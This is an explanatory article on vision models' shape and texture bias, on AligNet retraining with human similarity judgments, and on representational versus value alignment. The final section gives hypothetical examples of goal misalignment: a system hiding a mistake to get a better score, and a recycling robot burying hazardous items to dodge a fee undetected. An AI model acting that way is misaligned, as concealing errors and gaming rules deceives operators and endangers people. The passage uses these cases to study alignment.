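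The gap between SigLIP's score and the classifier's may have causes besides their use of shape. The anagrams imitate black paint on a grey background, and SigLIP's varied, captioned training images probably included more paintings than the classifier's ImageNet photographs. A classifier that recognises paintings poorly would score low even if it were sensitive to arrangement. The readouts also differed, with SigLIP comparing each image with written category names and the classifier using its ImageNet labels. There were only 72 pairs, so each is worth 1.4 percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

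### What the best models do differently

A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of patches and uses attention to update each patch's representation with information from other patches. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention to find out how far apart the patches needed to be to support a high configural shape score. When each patch in DINOv2 could use only patches within one or two steps on the grid, the score fell sharply, especially when the restriction was in the middle layers. The score hardly changed when each patch could use only patches further away. The ViT-B/16 classifier, which had a much lower score to begin with, depended less on distant patches.

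BagNets are convolutional networks that can only use small regions of an image, at most 33 pixels wide in the largest version. They label many ImageNet photographs correctly but score close to chance on the anagrams. The better models are therefore unlikely to succeed by using small clues at the seams between pieces, because a BagNet could use those too.

The researchers also measured how similar pictures were inside the models, using three kinds of pair, with 60 examples of each:

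- the same pieces forming different animals
- different pieces forming different animals
- different pieces forming the same animal

In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures made from the same pieces had the most similar representations. Just past the middle of the network, the animal began to affect similarity, and by the last layers, sharing pieces no longer did. In ResNet-50, pictures made from the same pieces were the most similar at every layer, so a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces had more similar representations than two wolves made from different ones.

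The distances between ResNet-50's representations depend more on the pieces than on the animal, which suggests that its wrong labels don't come from the readout alone. Models with a higher configural shape score represented pictures of the same animal as more similar in the last layer (r = 0.80), and shared pieces affected their representations less (r = −0.70). The same pattern held among DINOv2 models, which were trained without category labels.

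### Silhouettes

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a comparison of people and more than 200 networks in *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories in several ways. Some became black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. In others, many small objects filled the picture, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline.

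No network fully reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. The networks did consistently worse than people when only the overall silhouette could identify the object. The Rhein-Zeitung (2026) mentions cats that were labelled "crossword puzzle".

These results seem to conflict with those of Athreya and Malladi, who found most of their models more accurate than people on silhouettes. But the two studies used different models and images, and Athreya and Malladi included recent multimodal models, so these results don't show that people always recognise silhouettes better than AI does. Reproducing the whole human pattern is also a much stricter test than matching human accuracy in one condition, and a network could fail it and still recognise many silhouettes.

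### Shading and viewpoint

A silhouette removes texture, but it also removes shading and the shadows that one part of an object casts on another, which both carry information about three-dimensional shape. Earlier cue-conflict images removed too little, since the cat with elephant skin still showed traces of the original eyes and face. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues avoided both problems in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (May 2026) by building their images from computer models of objects.

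The images show 100 three-dimensional models from ten categories, such as elephants, butterflies, mugs and phones. Each model appears from 12 angles, with each of 100 textures at every angle, which makes 120,000 combinations. Each combination has a shaded version and a flat one in which only the outline shows the shape.

The researchers tested three versions of the ResNet-50 network and two transformers, ViT-16 and SWIN. They also tested 125 students, who named the shapes in one block of trials and the textures in another.

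| | Shape, flat | Shape, shaded | Texture, flat | Texture, shaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks (average) | 35% | 46% | 27% | 19% |
| People | 87% | 92% | 56% | about 58% |

People recognised shapes much better than any of the networks did. The comparison isn't quite equal, because people knew which cue to name, while the networks gave a single answer to each image. But this difference can't explain the gap, because even if every texture answer had counted as a correct shape answer, the networks would have averaged only 62 percent on flat images.

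Every network except SWIN named the shape more often than the texture, even without shading, which contradicts the simple claim that networks rely mainly on texture. For flat images, the networks' average texture bias, T / (S + T), was 44 percent. But their label matched neither the shape nor the texture in about 38 percent of those images, more often than it matched the texture.

A second experiment tested how shading affects recognition of objects from typical views, such as an elephant from the side, and unusual ones, such as an elephant from behind. People recognised typical views 95 percent of the time with or without shading, but shading raised their accuracy on unusual views from 85 to 94 percent. The networks gained more from shading on typical views, about 12 percentage points compared with 8 on unusual ones.

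Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while networks treat shading as another surface pattern, one they have seen more often in typical views. This may be right, but part of the difference could be a ceiling effect. People were already at 95 percent on typical views and had little room to improve there, while the networks had room to improve on both kinds of view.

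### Fragmented outlines

People can also recognise an object from only scattered pieces of its outline. To do so, they have to join the pieces into a contour, an ability called contour integration. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 50 people and 1,038 networks, using objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels.

People first saw a highly fragmented picture of an object, then less and less fragmented versions until they could name it. The fragments were either short lines that followed the direction of the outline or dots, which give no direction. The researchers also showed people and networks the complete outlines and the original colour images.

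People and networks were both perfect on the colour images, but some networks struggled with complete outlines. On the fragmented pictures, people's accuracy ranged from about 20 to 80 percent, depending on how much of the outline remained. Most networks were only slightly above chance (about 8 percent with 12 choices), and all were far less accurate than people. People and some of the networks did better with lines than with dots, so those networks made some use of the lines' direction.

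Seeing the same object several times may have helped people, because they could combine what they remembered from earlier versions, whereas a standard network treats each image separately. This could explain part of the gap between people and networks, but probably not why some networks had trouble with complete outlines.

The networks' ability to use contours seemed unrelated to how well they recognised objects overall. As Herzog and colleagues point out, recognising an object doesn't require contour integration. A network can score perfectly on the colour images and still fail almost completely when only fragments of the outline are left.

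### Preference and ability

A model that labels the cat with elephant skin as "elephant" may still have detected the cat's outline, but its readout may give more weight to the skin. Cutler and colleagues tested this by retraining ViT-16, the best of their five networks, on shaded images in which the texture did not help identify the shape.

In one version, the researchers changed only the readout. ViT-16's accuracy on shaded shapes rose from 62 to 97.7 percent, so its representations already contained most of the information needed to recognise these shapes, in a form that a linear readout could use. On flat shapes, it reached 83.4 percent. When they let every layer change, accuracy exceeded 97 percent on both kinds of image, which suggests that the original representations captured outlines less well than shaded shapes.

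These figures probably overstate how well the retrained network would do on new objects. The researchers set aside a fifth of the images for testing, but each of the 100 computer models of objects appeared in 1,200 shaded images. The network had therefore very likely trained on other images of the test objects and could have learned their particular shapes.

Retraining also doesn't necessarily make a network more like people. After training only on typical, shaded views, ViT-16 recognised flat shapes from unusual angles 97.2 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for people, even though its original errors on this task had looked like a basic weakness.

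Training can also improve contour integration. Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes networks without feedback connections that learned to join contours in a humanlike way. They did best after training on the kinds of contour people find easiest. Networks that fail on fragmented outlines, as in the results of Herzog and colleagues, may therefore lack suitable training rather than the capacity to learn.

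In the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that texture bias in convolutional networks that process an image in a single forward pass comes from their architecture. More or different data will not remove it, Kayyam argues, and only designs that combine information across the whole image can. BagNets support part of this argument, since a network limited to small regions cannot use an object's overall shape. But the difference between SigLIP and the ViT-B/16 classifier suggests that being able to combine distant parts of an image is not enough, because training also affects whether a transformer uses that ability.

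Other training methods have produced better results on three-dimensional shape. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, report that networks trained on sequences of views and information about the camera's movement were the first to match people's accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception. Such training may do more to make a network represent an object's structure than training on single labelled photographs does.

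A model that recognises objects well may still be bad at comparing shapes. Inside Government's *Auckland researchers find blindspots in AI vision* (2026) describes tests in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at naming objects but bad at comparing unfamiliar shapes or the lengths of lines. A model can use cues other than shape, including texture, to name a familiar object, but it has to compare unfamiliar shapes by their form.

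### From visual cues to concepts

When a model groups two ordinary photographs together, such as a lizard and a fruit, it is often unclear which visual cue was responsible. Designed images can change one cue while keeping the rest the same. They can also reveal differences between models and people that don't appear with everyday photographs.

Cutler and colleagues note that people rely mainly on shape to tell basic categories apart, such as birds and bears, but use texture more for finer distinctions. ImageNet requires both kinds of distinction, since its categories include hen and stingray as well as silky terrier and soft-coated wheaten terrier. Some of the networks' reliance on texture may therefore be a reasonable result of learning to tell breeds apart.

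Neither texture nor shape is enough for broad categories. A model could recognise a lizard and an owl from their silhouettes and still represent the lizard as more similar to a branch than to the owl.

The scores on anagrams and on the Levels triplets suggest that one model can be better than another at recognising shapes but worse at grouping objects as people do. SigLIP scored higher than DINOv2 on the anagrams, but DINOv2 agreed with people more often on coarse triplets. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different versions of these models.

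## Retraining models on human similarity judgments

If a trained model organises images differently from people, the obvious remedy is to train it further on human judgments. The THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million odd-one-out choices, but they cover only 1,854 photographs, one per object. Lampinen and Greff report that powerful vision models trained directly on these choices immediately overfit. The models fitted those photographs without learning a rule that carried over to others, and they lost many of their earlier skills.

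A ViT-B has about 87 million adjustable weights, so training can fit the human similarity judgments by moving the representation of each of the 1,854 images separately. The model may then still place a new photograph of a lizard near fruit. Any change to the weights can also disrupt representations that were useful before.

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained DINOv1 and SigLIP directly on THINGS, trying many settings. They measured how well each model could learn ImageNet categories from one labelled photograph per category. In almost every case, the retrained model was less accurate than the original.

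The small number of photographs may not fully explain this. The researchers' own method uses ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, but it kept most of its benefit for learning from few examples when they used about a hundredth as many, which is still about seven times the number in THINGS. They suggest that how the triplets are chosen also matters, as does whether the training data record a single choice or the probability of each answer.

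### How AligNet works

The method, called AligNet, appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. It uses the human data to make a limited adjustment to one model, the teacher. The teacher then labels millions of new triplets, and other models, the students, learn from those labels.

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, which had learned from images with text and represents each image with 1,152 numbers. The researchers froze its weights and trained only an affine transformation, which multiplies the representation x by a matrix and adds a constant list of numbers:

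x′ = Wx + b

W has 1,327,104 adjustable values and b has 1,152. The similarity of two images is the dot product of their transformed representations, and the softmax turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities.

A simple loss would reward the teacher for giving a high probability to the pair a person chose. But one recorded choice doesn't show how close the decision was. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore fitted VICE, the successor to SPoSE, to the THINGS choices and used it to estimate how likely people were to choose each pair. If p* is this estimate and q is the teacher's probability, the loss for one triplet is

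loss = Σ p* log(p*/q)

with the sum running over the three pairs. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Suppose people would choose the three pairs 50, 45 and 5 percent of the time. If the recorded choice was the first pair, the simple loss would keep pushing the teacher towards 100 percent for that pair. The loss based on probabilities is lowest when the teacher also gives 50, 45 and 5 percent.

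To this the researchers added a penalty:

λ‖W − cI‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, c is the average of W's diagonal entries, and the squared double bars mean the sum of all squared entries. λ sets the strength of the penalty, which, like Avitan and Golan's, keeps W close to a matrix that changes only the overall scale, so images tend to keep their nearest neighbours.

This adjustment raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.24 to 61.7 percent, compared with a noise ceiling of 66.67 percent.

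The researchers then computed the teacher's representations of the ImageNet photographs and sorted them into 500 clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each image to the nearest of 500 centres and moves each centre to the average of its images. The researchers drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for the three pairs. This step didn't need human judges or ImageNet's labels.

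Finally, the students learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, a kind of training known as distillation. Unlike the teacher, they could change all their weights. If S′ stands for the teacher's three similarities and S† for the student's, the loss for one triplet is

p = softmax(S′/1), q = softmax(S†/100)

loss = Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ* − θ†‖²

The numbers 1 and 100 are temperatures, which the researchers chose by trying different values. θ* stands for the student's original weights and θ† for its current ones. The last term penalises large changes to the weights, which helps the student keep what it has already learned.

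In an invented example of this step, a triplet contains a lizard and a frog from one cluster and a lime from another. The teacher's similarities are 3.0 (lizard–frog), 1.0 (lizard–lime) and 0.5 (frog–lime). The student's are 160, 260 and 100, so it pairs the lizard with the lime. After training, the student's similarities are 280, 110 and 60, so it pairs the lizard with the frog, as the teacher does.

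| Pair | Teacher's probability | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard–frog | 82% | 23% | 77% |
| Lizard–lime | 11% | 64% | 14% |
| Frog–lime | 7% | 13% | 9% |

The student's loss on this triplet, without the penalty, falls from 0.79 to 0.01, and its odd one out changes from the frog to the lime. It also learns that the lizard is slightly more similar to the lime than the frog is, which the choice alone would not have shown. With over a million photographs in the training set, moving each one separately is no longer an easy way to lower the loss. The student does better by learning changes that apply to lizards in general.

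### Agreement with people after retraining

The retrained students agreed with people much more often on the Levels triplets, which none of them had trained on.

| Student after AligNet | Coarse | Fine | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 67.09% | 58.93% | 93.80% |
| ViT-B | 67.72% | 60.02% | 93.99% |
| ViT-L | 68.60% | 59.51% | 94.24% |
| CapPa | 66.06% | 60.21% | 93.09% |
| DINOv1 | 65.70% | 62.92% | 94.03% |
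| DINOv2 | 68.56% | 62.24% | 93.45% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B) | 68.47% | 60.94% | 93.75% |
| Agreement among people | 61.92% | 65.92% | 89.21% |

Retraining narrowed the gap between the best and worst of these models' coarse scores from 22 points to less than three. (The article's main text gives the range after retraining as 65.70 to 68.56 percent, which leaves out ViT-L's slightly higher score.) ViT-L went from the lowest coarse score to the highest. Before retraining, the larger classifiers had matched people less well than the smallest, but they no longer had this disadvantage afterward.

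Gains on fine triplets were smaller, and DINOv1 did not improve at all. Muttenthaler and colleagues were surprised to find any improvement on these triplets, because the THINGS choices mostly compare different kinds of object. They saw a similar pattern in Peterson and colleagues' similarity ratings, where agreement improved for animals and cars but apparently not for fruit, furniture or vegetables. This may be because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles.

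The improvement extends beyond odd-one-out choices to two older datasets in which people arranged pictures on a screen. ViT-B's correlation with people's judgments rose from 0.056 to 0.748 on one and from 0.046 to 0.660 on the other.

The students' uncertainty also became more humanlike. On coarse triplets, its correlation with people's response times was between 0.479 and 0.506, compared with at most 0.184 before, although the supplement describes the new values as close to 0.4. Even 0.4 is higher than the 0.325 correlation between disagreement among people and their response times. But disagreement can take only five values, because each triplet has five answers, while a model's uncertainty varies continuously and can therefore follow response times more closely.

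### Why the students can beat the human figure

All seven student models scored higher than people on coarse triplets because the scoring compares each model with the majority answer, not because the models understand the images better.

Suppose that 60 percent of people would choose the starfish in some triplet and 40 percent would choose the cat. In a random group of five people, the majority will choose the starfish about 68 percent of the time. A model that always picks the starfish therefore matches the majority on about 68 percent of such triplets. One person matches the majority of the other four only about 53 percent of the time, if ties count as half a match.

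AligNet favours the most common answer because the teacher learned from the pooled choices of thousands of people. The THINGS results support this explanation. When scored against individual choices there, the students reached 59.44 to 62.54 percent, below the ceiling of 66.67 percent.

### What the human judgments contributed

The students learned from a large model that had seen far more images than some of them had, so they might have improved even if that model had never been adjusted to human judgments. To test this, Muttenthaler and colleagues ran a control, called UnAligNet, that repeated the procedure with the original SigLIP-So400m as the teacher. They also applied the linear adjustment to each student's own representations, without distillation. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to agreement on coarse triplets.

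| Model | Unadjusted teacher | Linear adjustment only | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | +18.7 | +6.2 | +27.0 |
| ViT-B | +20.1 | +4.9 | +31.6 |
| ViT-L | +22.3 | +6.4 | +33.2 |
| CapPa | +10.6 | +23.7 | +23.1 |
| DINOv1 | +3.4 | +5.4 | +13.3 |
| DINOv2 | −8.0 | +8.7 | +11.2 |
| SigLIP (ViT-B) | +4.8 | +21.3 | +21.6 |

About two thirds of the classifiers' gain came without any human judgments. The classifiers can't simply have imitated the unadjusted teacher, because it scored only 50.24 percent on coarse triplets and all three of them ended up between 56 and 59 percent. Drawing two images in each triplet from the same cluster probably helped.

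The human judgments mattered more for the other models. DINOv2 improved with the adjusted teacher but got worse with the unadjusted one. For SigLIP and CapPa, the linear adjustment alone achieved as much as the full method, so their representations already contained most of the information needed for humanlike broad groupings. The same adjustment did little for the classifiers, either because they lacked this information in a usable form or because 1,854 photographs were too few to extract it.

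The control also shows what the human judgments changed inside a model. The researchers measured how much the distance between pairs of ImageNet photographs changed during training, relative to all other changes. The table gives the results for ViT-B in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that a pair moved closer together.

| Relation | Example | AligNet | Unadjusted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
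| Same subordinate category | Two golden retrievers | −1.7 | +1.8 |
| Same basic category | Poodle and golden retriever | −1.5 | +1.4 |
| Same superordinate category | Poodle and owl | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Different superordinate categories | Owl and truck | +0.4 | −0.1 |

With AligNet, the closer two images are in the human hierarchy, the more they move towards each other, even though the students were not trained on the hierarchy itself. Training with the unadjusted teacher also brought poodles closer to owls, which fits the control's better coarse scores, but it pushed images of the same breed apart. Judging from examples, the researchers suspect that the control relied more on superficial differences, such as whether a photograph was in colour or black and white.

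They tested this with 49 people, who rated the similarity of the 200 pairs of photographs on which the two versions of ViT-B disagreed most. Both photographs in a pair came from the same ImageNet category. The ratings correlated at 0.641 with the similarities in the AligNet model and at −0.122 with those in the control. Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that AligNet represented as more similar. However, the instructions told people to judge content and ignore superficial visual features, which favours a model that groups by content. The result confirms that AligNet moved the model towards semantic judgments, but these 200 pairs are extreme cases, so they don't show how large the difference is for ordinary photographs.

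### Effects on other tasks

A more humanlike arrangement might also make a model more useful, for example by letting it learn a new category from a single photograph more easily. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this ability and several others by freezing the students' weights and fitting a readout.

| Test | What it involves | Result of AligNet training |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot classification | Learning categories from one labelled photograph each | Better in 32 of 40 comparisons |
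| BREEDS | Recognising, for example, dogs of breeds not used to fit the readout | Better for all models |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that models tend to get wrong | Better for all models in the main comparison, by up to 9.5 points |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur and other corruptions | 1.8 points better on average, but SigLIP models slightly worse |
| ImageNet-R | Sketches, sculptures and other renditions | 1.4 points better on average, but SigLIP models slightly worse |
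| BAPPS | Judging small distortions in patches of an image | Very small changes; DINOv1 worse on one part |

Some one-shot gains were large. DINOv2's accuracy on a pet-breed dataset, for example, rose to 2.7 times its original level. With ten labelled photographs per category, average accuracy rose by 2.4 points for ViT-S, 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L.

But the researchers attribute most of the improvement in one-shot classification to the teacher model and the distillation method rather than to human judgments, because AligNet and the control differed much less from each other than either did from the original models. The adjusted teacher still had a small, statistically significant advantage (p < 0.01). A ViT-B trained only on ImageNet can benefit from what SigLIP-So400m learned from a much larger collection of captioned images, whether or not the teacher has been adjusted to match human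 judgments.

Student models trained on randomly drawn triplets did clearly worse on one-shot tests than those trained on triplets drawn using clusters. Drawing the triplets using ImageNet's labels worked about as well as using clusters.

The BREEDS results are some evidence that the benefit doesn't come only from copying a stronger model. When the researchers trained SigLIP-So400m itself on the AligNet triplets, it also improved on all four BREEDS tests, though less than the other models did. They take this as a sign that the human data matter. The improvement could also come from extra training on clustered ImageNet photographs, and an unadjusted version of the same experiment would show whether it does.

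BREEDS is also a weaker test of generalisation to unfamiliar images than it seems. Its categories come from ImageNet, and AligNet draws its triplets from the ImageNet training set. The students had therefore probably seen breeds that the test treats as new, and had been trained on the teacher's labels for which other dogs those breeds resemble. A randomly initialised ViT-B trained only on AligNet almost matched the pretrained students on two of the four BREEDS tests, but it reached only about 27 percent on one-shot ImageNet classification, compared with 56 percent for SigLIP.

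Robustness depends much more on a model's original training than on AligNet. On ImageNet-A, the retrained ViT-B classifier was right 15.2 percent of the time and the retrained SigLIP 37 percent. In the same comparison, a ViT-B trained with CLIP's method scored 50 percent without retraining on human judgments.

Stronger models may also gain less from AligNet. SigLIP2, a newer version of SigLIP, still improved on most one-shot and BREEDS tests, but AligNet had little effect on its results for ImageNet-A and similar datasets, and sometimes made them worse.

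### Other ways to use human judgments

gLocal (2023), an earlier method from some of the same researchers, also learned a linear transformation from the THINGS choices. The researchers had found that a version without strong protection for local structure matched people slightly better but did worse on other tasks, so gLocal used a separate set of images to check that neighbours stayed close together. AligNet's linear adjustment doesn't need these extra images, and it matched people at least as well as gLocal on Levels.

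A linear adjustment takes much less compute than retraining a whole model, and for SigLIP it worked almost as well on coarse triplets. However, it can damage finer distinctions. It lowered ViT-S's agreement with people from 92.23 to 85.31 percent on class-boundary triplets and from 51.30 to 43.41 percent on fine ones, while AligNet improved both.

Other researchers train models on perceptual similarity, or how alike two pictures look. DreamSim learned from people's judgments of computer-generated images. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) extends the odd-one-out task by asking five people per triplet which image differs overall and which differs in a named respect. Two pictures can then count as similar in colour but different in shape, and a user can tell the model which matters. THINGS doesn't specify a criterion, so a model trained on it learns whatever mixture of criteria people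 used.

Researchers can also train a model to rely on the parts of an image that people consider important for recognising the object. Fel and colleagues did this in 2022, and it improved recognition. The approach could stop a model from using the branch to identify the lizard, but it doesn't directly train the model to group lizards with owls.

Mehta and Bonner showed with their eight broad categories that models can become more humanlike without any similarity judgments. AligNet also leaves some differences between models and people, since Born and colleagues could still predict people's choices better when they added context to the retrained models.

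### Later tests

The closest thing to a replication is in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, which compared nine AligNet models with their original versions.

| Measure | Original models | AligNet models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's THINGS choices | 48.0% | 57.9% |
| Correlation with activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex | 0.352 | 0.404 |
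| Average universality of the model's dimensions | 0.203 | 0.258 |

The first row is weak evidence because the test used the public THINGS choices, and AligNet's teacher had probably learned from many of them. The neural result is more informative because neither the teacher nor the students had trained on recordings from monkeys. Universality increased in eight of the nine models, which means that their dimensions became more like those of other vision models. The test is not fully independent because the two research teams come partly from the same institutes.

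Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied a different possible benefit in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*: whether people can understand what a model's features represent. They extracted features from six models that had not been retrained on human judgments, and showed people images that strongly activated each feature. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image, while others described the feature in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

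Models that matched people better on broad groupings had features that people understood better, while agreement on fine distinctions showed no such link. This supports AligNet's focus on broad structure, but the study tested only six models and doesn't show that retraining a model makes its features clearer. The clearest features also belonged to a supervised ViT-B, the kind of model that had one of the lowest coarse scores on Levels, so the link may depend on which version of a model researchers test or how they measure agreement.

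The link between human-like representations and robustness is similarly uncertain. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Hoak and colleagues of 118 vision models. Models with more human-like representations tended to be better at resisting tiny changes to images designed to mislead them, but the strength of this relationship depended on how the researchers measured similarity to people.

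### Should models organise images as people do?

The best argument for a human-like organisation is that people choose the categories a model has to learn. If someone gives a photo program one example of "furniture" or "toy", the program has to guess which other images the person would include. That guess is easier if images the person finds similar are close together in the model's representation. The argument holds even if human similarity judgments are incorrect, as long as they predict what the user means.

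For other purposes, correctness matters. Many people would group a dolphin with a shark rather than a cow, although dolphins are more closely related to cows. A photo search can reasonably use that grouping, but a tool for biologists should not. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest looking for ways to learn from human knowledge without copying human imperfections.

AligNet's losses cannot distinguish knowledge from prejudice. The teacher learns whatever predicts people's choices, and the students are trained to match the teacher. The 10 million triplets also include kinds of photograph that the THINGS participants never judged. The teacher seems to extend human judgments well on average, since its choices matched the majority's on 68.03 percent of coarse Levels triplets. But it could still make consistent errors on particular kinds of object, and all the students would learn them.

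Some tasks depend on differences that most people overlook, such as those between a poisonous mushroom and an edible lookalike, or between a cracked machine part and a sound one. AligNet moves images of the same kind closer together, which could make such differences harder to detect. The class-boundary scores show no such loss for ordinary categories, and the one-shot tests include fine distinctions between birds, cars and flowers. But these are all categories that people already recognise and name, so the results don't test what happens to distinctions that people don't make.

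Retraining also made the models' similarity structures much more like one another. If their mistakes became more alike too, combining several models to catch errors would help less.

Developers can sometimes use both arrangements. The linear adjustment leaves the original model unchanged, so a program could use the adjusted distances to find images a person would consider similar and the original representations to look for a crack or an unusual mushroom. Full retraining changes the representations themselves, so a developer who wanted both arrangements would have to keep two models.

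## How representational misalignment differs from value misalignment

AligNet changes which images a model treats as alike, but not the goals of a system built on that model. Value alignment means making an AI system pursue goals that people would endorse. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) quote a more demanding definition, under which an aligned system does whatever an individual or society thinks it morally ought to do. They find such definitions hard to turn into a plan, because people disagree about values and it is unclear whose should count. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, describes value alignment as a repeated, two-way process between people and machines.

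| | Representational misalignment | Value misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers compare | A model's similarity structure and people's | The goals a system pursues and the goals people would endorse |
| Typical evidence | Odd-one-out choices, similarity tables, patterns of error | Choices between outcomes, especially where the system could gain by acting against people's wishes |
| Example of a failure | Grouping a lizard with a lime | Hiding a mistake to get a better score |
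| What a remedy changes | Distances between representations | The rewards, instructions or feedback that shape the system's actions |

Researchers can compute a model's similarity structure from its representations, but they usually have to infer its goals from its behaviour, and the same action can serve several goals. The survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* notes that researchers therefore often judge value alignment by comparing outputs. This is risky because a system may appear aligned only under the limited conditions of a test.

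Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used remedy, also works on outputs. People rate a system's answers, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. Training then rewards the system for answers with high predicted ratings. Rane and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly how this changes a system's concepts, or whether it encourages human-like ones.

### One robot in four versions

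Suppose a robot at a recycling plant sorts waste into a recycling bin and a hazardous-waste bin. The operators want batteries and old phones in the hazardous bin, because both can catch fire in the press. A robot with human-like categories represents a battery as similar to a phone, while one with different categories represents it as similar to a drinks can, because both are shiny metal cylinders.

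The robot's goal can also vary. The intended goal is to put every item where the plant can handle it safely. The faulty goal is to avoid the fee for using the hazardous bin without getting caught.

| | Intended goal | Faulty goal |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like categories | Puts the phone and the battery in the hazardous bin | Buries both at the bottom of the recycling bin |
| Different categories | Puts the phone in the hazardous bin but leaves the battery with the cans | Buries the phone but leaves the battery in plain view with the cans |

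The battery ends up in the recycling bin in three of the four versions, so that outcome alone doesn't show what went wrong. Engineers could test the categories by computing which of a battery, a phone and a can is the odd one out in the robot's representations. They could test the goal by abolishing the fee. A robot with the faulty goal would then have no reason to hide the phone, but a robot with different categories would still leave the battery with the cans.

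The two problems also need different remedies. Retraining on human similarity judgments could make the robot represent the battery as more similar to the phone, which would fix the robot with the intended goal. The same retraining would make the robot with the faulty goal worse, because it would then hide the battery too. Correcting the goal would stop the hiding, but the robot would still group the battery with the cans.

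In practice, the remedies can overlap. If the operators penalise the robot for every battery in the recycling bin, it may learn to tell batteries from cans. But it could learn to recognise only the batteries it was penalised for, and still leave a disposable vape among the metal tubes.

An image classifier can be misaligned in its representations but not in its values, because it has a similarity structure but doesn't choose labels based on what will happen afterwards. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, say that there is no clear set of values an image classifier should learn beyond doing its task well, although some researchers add objectives such as fairness.

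A system can do serious harm without having a bad goal. Rane and colleagues mention an system that labelled Black people as primates and a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. They attribute the death to the car having no concept of someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Both outcomes violated people's values, but the relevant goals were those of the people who built and used the systems.

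### The claim that concepts come first

Rane and colleagues argue that developers need concept alignment before they can achieve value alignment. Concept alignment means making an AI system and people use matching concepts to describe a situation. In one of their examples, from child psychology, young children believe that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. An adult and a child who both want to share juice equally might still disagree about which glasses are fair because their concepts of quantity differ, and this can look like a conflict of values.

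The problem remains even when people and an AI system use the same words. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a part of a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the linguist observes fits all three. Similarly, an AI system could use "harmful" as people do in every case anyone has checked, but differently in a new one.

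The authors conclude that people and machines need a shared conceptual structure, not just a shared language. They also accept that similar representations don't guarantee this, because a model may have a human-like structure without using it as people would.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, by Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), gives the formal version of the argument. In that paper, a concept is part of someone's simplified picture of how the world works, such as which doors open. A concept in this sense is different from a similarity structure, so the results don't carry over directly to vision models.

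### Alice and the two cafés

A machine can try to learn what people want by watching what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees someone's path through a situation and infers the rewards that would explain it. By Bayes' rule,

P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R) × P(R)

where R is a possible set of rewards and P(R) is its probability before the observer sees the path. To calculate P(path | R), the observer usually assumes that the person knows how the situation works and acts more or less optimally.

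Rane and colleagues use an example to show what can go wrong. Alice wants a cup of coffee and strongly prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard. The only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know it is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes that she does know will conclude that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

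The remedy is to infer Alice's picture of the situation along with her preferences. If M is that picture, the formula becomes

P(R, M | path) ∝ P(path | R, M) × P(R, M)

To illustrate the difference, suppose Alice has a 95 percent chance of going where her preference and her picture of the city would lead her. Before watching her, both observers consider the two preferences equally likely. One assumes she knows about the unlocked building, while the other thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she does.

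| What the observers see | Probability that Alice prefers the bakery, assuming she knows | The same, allowing that she may not know |
|---|---|---|
| One visit to the fast-food restaurant while the courtyard is closed | 5.0% | 34.5% |
| Two such visits, and one to the bakery on a day when the street leads straight to it | 5.0% | 90.5% |

After one visit, the more flexible observer is unsure, which is reasonable because Alice may prefer fast food. The day with open access to the bakery resolves the uncertainty, because she would probably have gone back to the fast-food restaurant if she had preferred it. More days with a closed courtyard would not have helped, since Alice would keep going to the fast-food restaurant whichever café she preferred. An observer therefore needs to allow for people having a different picture of the world, and also to see them in situations where their preferences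 affect what they do.

The same mistake could affect real decisions. Rane and colleagues give the example of people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. A system that treats this as a lack of interest would stop offering them support they want.

### How large the error can be

Rane and colleagues use a mathematical result to limit how much this mistake can cost:

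gap ≤ γ × R_max × D / (1 − γ)²

The gap is the difference in total reward, in the real situation, between a machine that allows for Alice's picture of the city when learning from her and one that doesn't. R_max is the size of the largest possible reward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value a reward keeps if it comes one step later.

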